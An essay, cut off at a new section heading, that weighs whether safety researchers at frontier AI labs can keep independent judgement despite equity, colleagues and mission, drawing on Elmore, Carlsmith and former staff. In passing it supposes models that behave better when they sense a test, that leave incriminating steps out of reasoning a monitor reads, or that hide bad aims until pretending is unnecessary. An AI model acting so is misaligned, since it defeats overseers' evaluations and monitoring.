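# Can a Safety Researcher Inside a Frontier AI Lab Keep Independent Judgement, and What Evidence Would Show It?

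## What pulls on a safety researcher's judgement at an AI company

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each employs safety researchers to find or reduce the dangers of those models. Many of these researchers took the job because they think advanced AI could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction. But they are paid by companies that sell this technology, and people inside and outside the labs disagree about whether researchers in that position can still judge it fairly.

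Most safety research at an AI company is experimental. Some researchers test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, before the company decides whether to release it. Others train a model to have a known flaw, such as a habit of deceiving its users, so they can test a safety technique on it. Still others study how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves, or try to interpret a model's internal activity.

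People who don't work at a frontier lab depend on what its safety researchers tell them. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher who was about to join a lab's safety team, gives as attractions of such a job access to models that may be well ahead of anything public, the computing power to experiment on them, and a close view of how a company decides what to build and release. A regulator or an academic can test only what the company has released or chosen to share. If tests before a release turned up something alarming and a manager dismissed it, the people who knew would be insiders. That is why their word carries weight, even after they leave. The essay mentions, for example, an OpenAI whistleblower who testified before a Senate committee.

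### Belief, choice of work, and speech

Distortion here means a shift in what someone believes, studies or says that follows an interest and that the evidence does not warrant. A researcher who arrives frightened, sees the internal test results and relaxes has moved toward her employer's view, but if the results justify the change, she has learned something. *Reasons for and against* allows that a newcomer's views may move closer to the truth if people at the lab have the more accurate picture. An outsider who cannot see the results will find it hard to tell learning from distortion.

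A researcher's beliefs, choice of work and speech can each go wrong while the other two stay sound. Suppose a researcher finds that a new model behaves better when its input contains signs of a test, which would mean that the company's safety tests make the model look safer than it is. The finding could delay a release. Over the next few months, without any new evidence, she comes to regard it as a quirk of her set-up. Her belief has gone wrong, but she still works on the finding and honestly tells anyone who asks that it is probably nothing.

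She might instead stay just as worried and admit it freely, but spend the year on a tidier problem that her manager likes better, so nobody learns how common the behaviour is. Or she might stay worried and work on the behaviour full time, but talk about the model's good results when a regulator asks about it.

An outsider needs a different tool to guard against each of these. Guaranteeing free speech does not help when a researcher has talked herself out of her own finding, because she already says what she believes. A survey of a lab's staff would not reveal the experiments that nobody ran, even if everyone answered candidly. Some critics call distortion "corruption" when it lasts and favours the employer, though in this debate the word does not imply bribery and usually does not imply lying.

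A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person's duty to judge fairly competes with something they stand to gain or lose. A judge who owns shares in the company on trial has a conflict of interest even if her ruling is faultless. One way a conflict of interest can distort a person's beliefs is through motivated reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion partly because they want it, usually without noticing. For instance, they might search for errors in an alarming result but accept a reassuring one without checking it.

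A selection effect is a difference between groups caused by who joins or leaves them. It can fill a lab with optimists without changing anyone's mind. Suppose fifty researchers are relaxed about AI and fifty are worried. If forty of the relaxed ones and ten of the worried ones take jobs at labs, 80% of the insiders will be relaxed and 80% of the outsiders will be worried. So a difference of opinion between insiders and outsiders is, by itself, weak evidence that working at a lab changes researchers' judgement.

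### Money

Salaries at frontier labs are high, but the larger sums are in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in the company. The value of this equity rises and falls with the company's commercial success. Companies usually hand it over in instalments across several years, so a researcher who resigns early loses the remaining instalments.

In November 2026 Anthropic's initial public offering, the largest on record, set a market price for its staff's shares. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026), from the Associated Press, reports that the company sold roughly 956 million shares at $83 each and existing stockholders sold about 24 million more, for total proceeds of about $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according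 to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* that the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion at the offer price, or about $44 million each, and that at least 400 early hires had $100 million or more. The average probably overstates what a typical researcher has. The seven co-founders' stakes are worth about $140 billion at that price. If the $232 billion includes those stakes, everyone else averages a little over $17 million. Without the 400 early hires, who hold at least $40 billion, the remaining staff would average at most about $11 million, which is still far more than most people earn in a lifetime.

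The sum also changes every day. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, a Thursday, and closed at $87.64 the following Monday. Over that period, an employee whose holding was worth $44 million at the offer price lost about $12.6 million on paper.

A lock-up, which bans share sales for a set period after a listing, applies to most Anthropic shareholders for up to 180 days and to the co-founders for up to 365. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and, Fore reports, another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Until then, a researcher who reports bad news about a model may be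 putting most of her own wealth at risk.

After that, the listing has the opposite effect and weakens the financial pull. *Reasons for and against*, which predates the listing, treats this pull as somewhat weaker at Google DeepMind and Meta, where staff hold publicly traded shares, than at Anthropic and OpenAI, where staff could rarely sell theirs. From spring, an Anthropic researcher who dislikes having a stake in the company will be able to sell most of it and buy something else. She will still have any unvested equity.

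OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, and its employees turn shares into cash when the company arranges a sale. The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket* reports that more than 600 current and former staff sold $6.6 billion worth in October 2025, and that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across about 4,000 people, Fortune (2026) reported from figures in the *Wall Street Journal*. CTech also describes one-time bonuses for research and engineering staff, some worth several million dollars. Google DeepMind's researchers receive shares in its parent, Alphabet, which also earns money from search and advertising, so a delayed model would presumably cost them proportionately less.

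### Giving it away

Many of these people say they plan to donate much of this money, and Anthropic adds to what its employees give. About half of its staff take part in its equity donation programme. Canelakes reports, from plan documents filed with Anthropic's listing papers, that the company matches pledged shares three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. Employees have said the match is capped at half of an early employee's equity and a quarter of a later one's. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion, enough to draw roughly $53 billion more from the company at $95 a share.

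Anthropic's donation match can give an employee who pledges equity to charity more reason to care about the share price than a colleague who keeps everything. Suppose an early employee with $40 million in equity pledges half. She keeps $20 million, and the company adds $60 million in stock to her pledge, so her charities get $80 million. If the shares fall by a tenth before anyone can sell, she loses $2 million and the charities lose $8 million. If she minds both losses equally, dollar for dollar, her stake in the share price is $100 million, two and a half times the $40 million it would have been without the match. Even if she cared nothing for her own wealth, she could still have a serious conflict of interest because of the money going to her charities. For a later employee who pledges a quarter on the one-for-one terms, the multiple is 1.25.

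The company's other giving works similarly. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% of the company for each 50% rise in value above a set baseline. The co-founders have pledged 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but the listing papers describe these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force.

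Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to offer a match on this scale. According to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025), OpenAI told current and former staff in November 2025 that they could once again donate eligible shares, about 18 months after first promising them a donation round. This allows staff to give away shares they hold but does not add to them.

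### Status, friends, secrets and the mission

A researcher who turned down all equity could still feel most of the other pulls on their judgement. Lab employees disagree about whether money or the influence of colleagues matters more.

A job at a frontier lab carries prestige, which grows as AI becomes more important. A lab is also among the best places to learn the trade, and *Reasons for and against* counts this "career capital" as a benefit. A researcher who resigns keeps some of it, because former lab employees tend to have good prospects and an audience. But she loses her standing in a group whose opinion she has come to value, as she would if she stayed and managers stopped including her.

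Colleagues influence a researcher's beliefs more directly. The same essay's rule of thumb is that people's views drift toward the median of what they read and whom they talk to, unless they are very sure of their views and very good at arguing for them. The median person at a lab may be less frightened of future systems than the newcomer is. The newcomer's views can drift without anyone applying pressure, because the colleagues are clever and friendly, have thought about the subject for years, and sit nearby every day, while the people who disagree with them are online.

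Secrecy strengthens that, because an insider knows things she may not discuss outside. Only other insiders can fully check her reasoning about them, and they share her employer and most of her incentives. Access to unreleased models is also a pull. A researcher who left after two years of working with them would go back to guessing about them like everyone else. If she thinks the next two years will be decisive, she will find that access hard to give up.

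Belief in the mission may be the hardest pull for a researcher to notice, because it feels like conscience. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a listing, that purpose is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A researcher who believes that her company will handle powerful AI more carefully than its rivals has a reason to want it to win, and so to count a delayed release or a lost customer as a loss for safety. The belief could be right, but *Reasons for and against* warns that it cannot be right about every lab at once, so if researchers at several competing labs all believe this about their own, some of them are mistaken, even though they feel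 just as sincere as the rest.

Anthropic's governance reflects some concern about financial interests of this kind. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's directors, and Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial stake in the outcome. But the safety researchers whose findings inform the board's decisions usually own shares in the company.

People who accept that these pulls exist draw three different conclusions. Some think the pulls are too strong and too hard to notice for anyone to withstand, so anyone who joins a lab and stays will eventually think, work or speak in its favour. Others, including some who have taken such jobs knowing the risk, think a researcher can keep her judgement if she has considered views, enough savings to quit and friends outside the lab, and that what she can learn and change inside justifies the risk. A third group points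 out that outsiders also have funders, friends and reputations to protect, and prefers to judge everyone by how their forecasts turn out.

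## The case that a lab will bend the judgement of anyone who joins

*Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025) is the bluntest statement of the view that nobody withstands these pulls. Elmore wants AI companies to stop training larger models until someone knows how to make them safe. She was writing for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and she told the many who worked at frontier labs to quit.

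Part of her case is that one altruist who joins a company of a thousand people, with investors to satisfy and rivals to beat, will not change its direction. She thinks the influence "goes entirely the other way". Jason, a commenter on her post who takes no side on whether people should work at labs, suspects that almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them. That can't be true on average, because any influence one person exerts is influence that someone else receives.

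Suppose a researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% joins 999 people who all put it at 10%. Each year, everyone moves a tenth of the way toward the average view of everyone else. After one year she is at 46%, and her colleagues have each moved up by 0.004 of a percentage point. After five years she is at about 34%, and they have each moved up by less than 0.02 of a point. Their shifts add up to as much as hers, but only hers is large enough to notice.

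In practice, influence is less evenly spread than this. A researcher who runs the tests before a release may sway the few managers who decide on it, but she probably never talks to most of the thousand. Elmore herself thought in 2016 that safety-minded people should join OpenAI, because the labs were then small enough for a few recruits to affect their standards and culture. She thinks that chance ended around the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, once the companies had a valuable product and were racing each other. In her view, OpenAI showed over the next two years that it considered its safety teams expendable, and Anthropic was starting to do the same.

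If Elmore is right about OpenAI, its safety researchers failed to steer the company, but that doesn't show that their judgement changed. A researcher who argues against a release and loses may still see the danger as clearly as before. Elmore conflates powerlessness with distorted judgement, and she offers much less evidence for the latter. She acknowledged under the post that she had left out a lot of the evidence.

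### Silence

Elmore thinks the worst effect of lab jobs is that they keep people who understand the danger from speaking about it. Some have signed non-disclosure agreements. Others want a lab to hire them one day, or want to cooperate with people who work at one, or assume that the labs must be good because their friends think so. Most of these reasons apply equally to an academic who has never worked at a lab.

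Insiders who plan to speak up in an emergency have a further reason to wait. Even if the law stops a company from firing a researcher who goes public, managers can keep her away from sensitive work afterwards, so she will probably get only one chance. She will want to save it for evidence that nobody can dispute. That evidence may arrive too late, or the danger may build up so gradually that no single finding seems worth losing her access over.

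Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the most detailed reply to Elmore, accepts that people may hold back for such reasons. But he thinks this is a bigger problem among those who want jobs in AI policy, and is at most a reason for some people to keep their distance from labs. He also thinks lab experience gives people a better platform, because they know more and outsiders can see that they do. He gave the example of safety work that Google DeepMind had just published, which he thought would have influenced public debate much less if an unaffiliated group had written it.

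Elmore considered such papers toothless. She doubts that the science can be finished in time, and would rather persuade the public that it is wrong to keep training bigger models before anyone knows they will be safe. The two disagree here mainly about what would make AI safe. If public pressure is the best hope, it is a serious loss when a thousand knowledgeable people say little. If safety depends more on scientists reaching a consensus, a lab researcher who publishes good work and stays out of politics may do more good than harm.

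### Safety work that serves the company

Long hours probably strengthen the influence of colleagues. Ellen warned in an earlier post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, that working long hours for a for-profit company, surrounded by people paid the same way, makes it hard to keep one's bearings. Long hours also leave a researcher little time or energy for critics. Ellen gives the example of a safety researcher at a lab who offered to read his outline of the problem of controlling advanced AI, mentioned being low on energy, and never got back to him. This is weak evidence, because people leave long documents unread for many reasons.

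His point about orders is stronger. Managers can tell a safety researcher to do work she never agreed to, and fire her if she refuses. Ellen thought competition was already changing what the companies wanted. DeepMind had merged with Google Brain, another of Google's AI research groups, to do research it could commercialise, and Anthropic had pitched investors a model ten times more capable.

Safety work can end up serving the company without anyone ordering it. Some people who advise engineers against lab jobs argue that institutional pressure turns most safety research into support for scaling, or building ever larger and more capable models, whatever the researchers intend. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to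 get models to do what people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Tests for dangerous abilities can also serve the company, because a test of how well a model carries out a long, difficult task gives engineers a score to raise.

Even research that is never used in a company's product can help sell it. Ellen argues that a company that looks serious about safety finds it easier to recruit idealistic engineers and to lobby politicians. A researcher could do honest work on a hard problem and still make it easier for the company to defend its next, riskier model.

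Commercially useful safety work can still be good. A company has strong commercial reasons to stop its models from helping someone make a biological weapon, so its interest and the public's largely coincide there. The worry applies much more to dangers that won't affect the company's business until they occur. If a training method will fail only on systems far more capable than today's, customers won't complain about it this year, and a researcher who studies it has to justify her time in some other way.

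Ellen (2025), in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, went further and argued that these researchers had significantly sped up AI development from the start, while giving flawed safety reasons for doing so. This seems to conflict with the claim that one employee can't influence a lab, but an exchange under Elmore's post suggests how both could be true. One commenter was surprised that salaries were so high if the people earning them weren't really helping the companies. Another replied that they could be helping to build lucrative AI without making the company any more careful.

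### Six distortions, described from inside

The most detailed account of how labs affect safety researchers' thinking comes from someone who works at one. It describes six distortions, most of which would seem sensible to the person affected.

Researchers drift toward work that helps the product. Suppose one method stops a chatbot from inventing facts, and another would detect a kind of deception that no current model is capable of. The company can use the first method next month, so the people working on it get the computing power and the praise. This pressure may have grown. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a researcher named Hilton, who was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt relatively well insulated from commercial pressure there but suspects that would be different now.

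Once a method works, few people at a lab have much reason to ask how it might fail later. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning might catch most of its cheating today, but a more capable model might learn to leave out the incriminating steps. If the researcher who built the monitor looks for the point at which it fails, she may undermine her own good result and lose the support of colleagues who rely on it.

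Staff also come to treat the company's success as good in itself. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes how this happened at Anthropic, where he led a research infrastructure team. At first the company was unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually, he writes, it came to welcome progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Each step looks reasonable to someone who believes that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. But that belief also gives employees a reason to think badly of the rivals, because Anthropic's speed is harder to justify on safety grounds if OpenAI has good intentions too.

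Zarkesh had doubts while he worked there, but says he didn't fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning until he left. Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, told a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he did sometimes sense "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead.

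Zarkesh's letter is good evidence that an intelligent, well-meaning employee can fail to notice that his judgement has been bent, but he was not a safety researcher. He also had hundreds of conversations with people outside Anthropic, which took up much of the three months after he left. If people drift toward the views of those they talk to, his views would probably have shifted whether or not he had been wrong before. He does give Anthropic a great deal of credit for costly decisions, such as delaying its next large training run, so he doesn't seem to hold a grudge.

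Another distortion is trusting what is visible over abstract argument. A researcher who has watched a model behave well in thousands of conversations may struggle to take seriously the idea that a model with bad aims would behave just as well until it no longer needed to pretend. The conversations can't show whether the model's aims are good or bad, because they would look the same either way. Still, abstract arguments are often wrong, and the insider who describes this habit thinks AI-risk forums outside the labs would benefit from a little more of it.

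People at labs also tend to favour small improvements to widely used systems. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, a researcher who makes its harmful answers 1% rarer does measurable good. A new way of training models might matter far more, but if it has only a one in twenty chance of working, it is an unattractive way to spend a year. That choice is sensible for each researcher, but if they all make it, nobody tries the ambitious idea.

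The sixth distortion is overrating inside knowledge. Daniel Ellsberg, the military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger of this when Kissinger was about to gain access to highly classified intelligence. He said that people with such access soon stop learning from people without it, because they keep wondering what those people would say if they had seen the same material. Ellsberg thought it took two or three years to discover how often the secret material is wrong or incomplete. Many lab employees have worked at their lab for less time than that. A researcher who has used an unreleased model may dismiss an academic's objection even when nothing about the new model resolves it.

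The insider who describes all six advises people to spend time both inside and outside labs, rather than avoid labs, and to try to correct for the distortions of each. Outsiders' views are distorted too, in roughly the opposite direction. This advice can work only if people can notice a distortion while it is affecting them, which Elmore thinks lab employees mostly fail to do.

### Who would take the jobs

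Jason asked Elmore what would happen if effective altruists left the labs en masse, and whether their replacements might make things worse. She expected almost nothing to change at the labs, but thought effective altruism would have a clearer message and be more likely to do good.

A commenter on Ellen's post expects the replacements to be less skilled and less motivated by safety on average. The commenter also expects that losing an organisation's most persuasive worriers would leave everyone else there less worried, because colleagues' beliefs tend to converge. Elmore's mechanism works in this direction too. In the example of the thousand employees, the lone worrier shifts her colleagues too little to see in any one of them, but a few hundred worriers would shift them much more.

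Ellen would rather see the labs hire less talented replacements, because a whole community that openly refused these jobs would make it clear to the public that it does not condone the work.

The argument that someone worse would otherwise do the work bears on whether a researcher should take the job, but not on whether the job will bend her judgement. Finding it convincing could even be a symptom of bent judgement. Staff at every competing lab can make the same argument, and it would excuse almost anything. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that many safety researchers he knows feel trapped by it, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

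### Whether anyone resists

Cotton-Barratt told Elmore that inevitable corruption didn't match his impression of people at labs, and asked how she thought it showed. He was glad for people to consider that they might be, in her phrase, a supervillain's henchmen, because it could help them notice things they would otherwise overlook, but he objected to her presenting it as the deep truth of the situation. His impression is also weak evidence, since a friend who sees someone every month would find it hard to notice a slow change. Jason's reply included some precautions a researcher could take, but he was open to the answer that none would work.

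Better evidence comes from what insiders have said while still employed. Benton says that many people he worked with at Anthropic are very frightened of what their own models could lead to. His manager there, Evan Hubinger, has publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. After Coxon resigned, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at the company had publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe. These people have neither gone quiet nor persuaded themselves that everything is fine.

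Someone who thinks that labs bend everyone could answer that people with sound judgement leave and the rest adjust. But that answer treats both leaving and staying as evidence for the theory, so nothing a researcher does could count against it. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, left in February 2026. VKTR's *A World in Peril* quotes his resignation letter, in which he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself as well as in the organisation. Calling this hard is a weaker claim than Elmore's, and the testimony of former staff supports it much better.

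A few insiders who keep their judgement are enough to refute "You will be corrupted" as a prediction about everyone. But working at a lab could still bend most people's judgement, and it is hard to be sure that even those few have escaped the effect. Hubinger's estimate is alarming by most standards, but nobody knows what it would be if he had spent the same years at a university.

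## The case that a researcher can join and stay independent

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is the fullest public defence of joining a lab. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had studied the risks of AI for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. He explains why he was leaving to help write the document that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, though he expected the job to put pressure on his judgement.

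Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, though he was less sure than he would have liked. But he didn't think his decision depended on this, because a person can do good work inside a harmful institution. This view helps his independence, since a researcher who could justify her job only by believing in her employer would have a strong motive to keep believing. Carlsmith could decide that Anthropic does more harm than good and still think his own work there worthwhile. But this view also makes it easier to stay whatever the company does.

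### What he said against his new employer

Carlsmith wrote that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could cause this. He thought nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The best plan he knew of, which he had spent much of the year writing up, was to get lucky or to get AI systems to solve the problem. He believed the medical and economic benefits don't justify the risk, and that the only real argument for a company to go ahead is that someone else will if it doesn't. He also thought a wiser world would forbid all these companies from trying to build superintelligence.

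He also criticised Anthropic for its past use of secret agreements that stopped people from disparaging it, and for a public comment on its behalf that gave a misleading picture of them. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would.

A lab might tolerate the double-digit figure because talk of extinction makes its products sound powerful, which is why some people think AI companies talk about it. That motive explains the rest poorly, since a company gains little from a new employee writing that it has no adequate plan and that he may one day have to quit. Carlsmith wrote all this before his first day, so it is good evidence of the judgement he brought to Anthropic but can't show whether he kept it.

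One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found Carlsmith's statement incredible because it read like a full justification for turning the job down. The critic thought Carlsmith was straining to defend a choice he knew was wrong. Another commenter replied that Carlsmith probably just weighed the arguments differently. The statement fits both readings, because someone could list strong objections and then overrule them whether they were reasoning honestly or rationalising.

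The critic also complained that Carlsmith had ignored the option of working against the labs, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. This isn't quite fair, because Carlsmith did consider the argument that people who want to restrain AI development should work outside the companies. He answered that insiders can help too, by sharing evidence of danger or getting their company to support regulation. But he said that much of his uncertainty was about how the job compared with his own alternatives, and that he wouldn't explain the details, so readers can't check a large part of his decision.

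### His precautions

Carlsmith's best protection against distorted beliefs is that he had already published his core views. His team at Open Philanthropy tried to write so that a thoughtful reader who didn't trust the staff could follow the argument and either accept it or find the mistake. Critics can read his later work in the same way. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% before joining a lab and at 5% two years later. A published record of her earlier views shows how worried she used to be, which she might otherwise forget, and lets anyone ask which of her old arguments she now rejects. If she points to an experiment, others can judge whether it justifies the change, but if she can only say that the danger feels more manageable now, her views have probably drifted.

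He also planned to keep in touch with people who hold a variety of views about AI. This precaution addresses the influence of colleagues, which may be the strongest pull he faces, but it is his vaguest. He didn't say whom he would talk to or how often, and an occasional dinner with a critic would do little to offset a working week at the lab. He also acknowledged that Anthropic already employs so many safety researchers that they may fall into groupthink or hesitate to criticise it, and that he was adding to this problem by joining.

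Carlsmith hoped that if he concluded the job was a mistake, he would simply admit it and leave. But the job might by then have distorted the judgement he needed to reach that conclusion. A condition set in advance would help, and he set one for his writing. He had negotiated considerable freedom to write in public, and if he couldn't do roughly the writing he wanted, he would take that as a strong reason to leave. He named no comparable condition for Anthropic's conduct, and thought that if he left, it would most likely be to do better work elsewhere.

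Readers asked him what would make it right for Anthropic to drop out. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic too, has answered a similar question. He would want no further part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether other companies and governments would respond or just laugh and carry on. That is a sensible question, but it leaves a lot of room for motivated reasoning, because anyone who would rather not stop can nearly always find reasons to think that stopping wouldn't work.

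### The promise he would not make

Carlsmith refused to promise that his views would not move closer to those of other Anthropic staff. He said he did not have a strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions.

A researcher would be wrong to promise never to move toward her colleagues' views, though the worry behind such a promise is understandable. Suppose Anthropic's researchers find a reliable way to detect whether a model is deceiving them. Someone who had made that promise would have to ignore the method. Her colleagues would also still be determining her opinions, because she would have to stop agreeing with any claim they came to believe. One commenter on *Reasons for and against* suspects that the few people who are immune to peer pressure are usually too contrary for any organisation to want them.

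A researcher can correct in advance for some of the bias she expects a lab to give her. If only evidence will change her estimate of a risk, her estimate today should equal the average of what she expects it to be later. Suppose she now puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, but expects that after two years at a lab she will, on average, put it at 12%. Either she already has reason to think the risk is 12%, and should say so today, or she expects her estimate to fall eight percentage points for reasons other than evidence. In the second case, she should add about eight points to her later estimate.

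Carlsmith made no such forecast about himself, but he thought he was substantially more worried about AI systems with bad aims than the typical person at Anthropic, so he could guess which way his colleagues would influence his views. The accounts that former staff such as Zarkesh published in 2026 give him more reason for caution than he had when he wrote.

### Taking the equity for now

Carlsmith intended to arrange his life so that he would be comfortable leaving Anthropic or seeing its shares lose their value. He already owned shares in other companies whose fortunes depend on AI, and he admitted that some risk of bias would remain.

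One reader asked Carlsmith why he was taking equity at all. The reader thought that someone whose work might show that a model is unsafe to train further or release should first make sure that saying so won't cost him a fortune. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. Equity could bias his view of the danger, or he could see the danger clearly and still prefer the choice that kept him rich. He wrote that refusing equity would do much to prevent both, although people on a cash salary can also be afraid to make trouble.

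He decided to accept it for now. He cited the good he could do by donating it, but he also gave less flattering reasons: he wanted security, the freedom to fund his own projects, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children.

He was also unsure what rule would be best for safety researchers in general. A lab could pay them entirely in cash, with a package worth as much as everyone else's, so they would lose no money by working on safety. If they were expected to turn down their equity without replacement, they would earn far less than colleagues who make the models more capable, and some good researchers who care about both safety and money would choose capabilities work instead. This is a good reason not to require every safety researcher to give up equity, but a weaker reason for any one of them to keep it, since he can refuse it without asking others to do the same.

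The weak part of Carlsmith's plan is keeping the equity "for now". He said he would give it up if he later decided that he should, but Anthropic's listing has presumably made it worth much more than when he joined, and he has had time to get used to having it. A researcher who wanted to bind herself could settle the terms before starting, for instance by committing to sell everything as soon as the rules allow.

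### Whether equity sways the people who hold it

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, told the same reader that equity had very little effect on Thomas's decisions. Thomas had perhaps never thought about the value of the shares when arguing internally for things that would cost the company money. Thomas has made a legally binding pledge to give half of the shares to charity, expects to donate most of the rest, and would put more effort into reducing taxes if money were a strong motive.

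A commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect. The commenter is right, and experiments on professionals with conflicts of interest test the same point. If equity had biased an employee's judgement without her noticing, she would give the same sincere report as an employee it hadn't affected. Thomas conceded that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical but remained confident in the conclusion.

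Thomas also argued that other Anthropic employees plan to donate vastly more than Thomas ever could, mostly to causes that Thomas also supports. So even without any shares, Thomas would have about 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If that is true, refusing equity would reduce the bias only a little, and a large bias would remain. Karnofsky made a similar point about himself when Adam Scholl asked whether he was doing anything about his financial interest in AI. His wife is Anthropic's president, and he said he couldn't claim to be impartial whether or not she kept her equity.

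How much equity matters probably depends on a person's role. Suppose an employee with $10 million in shares argues for delaying a release. Her argument makes the delay one percentage point more likely, and a delay would cut the share price by 10%. Speaking up costs her $10,000 on average, which she could easily ignore if she thought lives were at stake. Now suppose she runs the company's most important safety test. Reporting a bad result would make the company 50 percentage points more likely to abandon its best models, which would cut the share price by 80%. That report costs her $4 million on average. People rarely do this calculation, but it suggests that Thomas could be right about an engineer on the pretraining team and the reader could be right about someone who judges whether models are safe.

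Another commenter wondered whether a man was right for the job if equity could sway his judgement. Someone replied that these decisions will rarely look like a choice between money and human survival. Nobody can measure the risk well, so it usually won't be obvious that a particular release endangers everyone or that a particular delay would help. Even honourable people can then talk themselves into the convenient answer. I find this the most convincing argument in the thread for refusing equity, because it applies even if the holder isn't greedy.

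Thomas thinks other biases are far larger than the one from equity, including a comfortable high-status job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of having inside knowledge. Thomas estimates that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects someone's outlook on these questions at least ten times as much as equity does. This is a guess from someone who holds equity. Even if it is correct, it doesn't follow that researchers should keep their shares. One participant accepted that colleagues probably matter more than equity, and concluded that people at labs should both refuse equity and have an explicit plan for resisting their colleagues' influence.

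### What he and others have done since

Carlsmith's work since joining Anthropic gives a little evidence of independence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which came out about two months after he started, sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models. Carlsmith has described it as partly an attempt by the company to restrict itself, because Claude is meant to refuse to help even Anthropic abuse power. But Anthropic approved the document and controls the training, so it has probably given up little so far by accepting the restriction.

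A better sign came in March 2026, four months after Carlsmith started the job. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) examines how people could slow or stop AI development when safety requires it. He was writing only for himself, and he had noted before joining that AI companies have strong incentives to resist such restraint. The job had not kept him from writing about the subject, though slow changes in his beliefs would take longer to show.

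There is less evidence from other labs, but it also suggests that researchers can stay independent. A commenter under Carlsmith's statement noted that several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely, and strong public support. (Carlsmith hadn't signed, mainly because he was unsure what "strong public support" should mean, but said he still might.) The signatures show that some people at all three labs have been willing to oppose their employer's central project in public, though several signatures from companies with thousands of staff are weak evidence about the typical employee.

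Others have shown independence by leaving. In spring 2024 many safety-focused employees, some very senior, left OpenAI after losing confidence that its leaders would put enough weight on safety. Thomas says Anthropic is full of people who quit OpenAI in protest. Those who joined Anthropic judged OpenAI harshly but went to a competitor, and they may have been readier to see OpenAI's faults than Anthropic's.

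Benton is a clearer case, because he left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. He wrote that it was partly luck that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's worst. A researcher who had come to see Anthropic as more careful than its competitors could easily have credited its caution instead.

Whether people like Benton should leave is a separate dispute. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) argues against the idea that everyone at a lab who worries about AI should quit. He would prefer a global pause, but wants a backup in case it fails. In his backup plan, the leading safety-minded companies stop just short of superintelligence and use whatever lead they have to make it safe. This depends on insiders who can recognise when to stop and will say so while rivals are catching up. The plan fails if they have gradually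 learned to think it is always slightly too early to stop.

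## The case that outsiders are distorted too, and how forecasts test it

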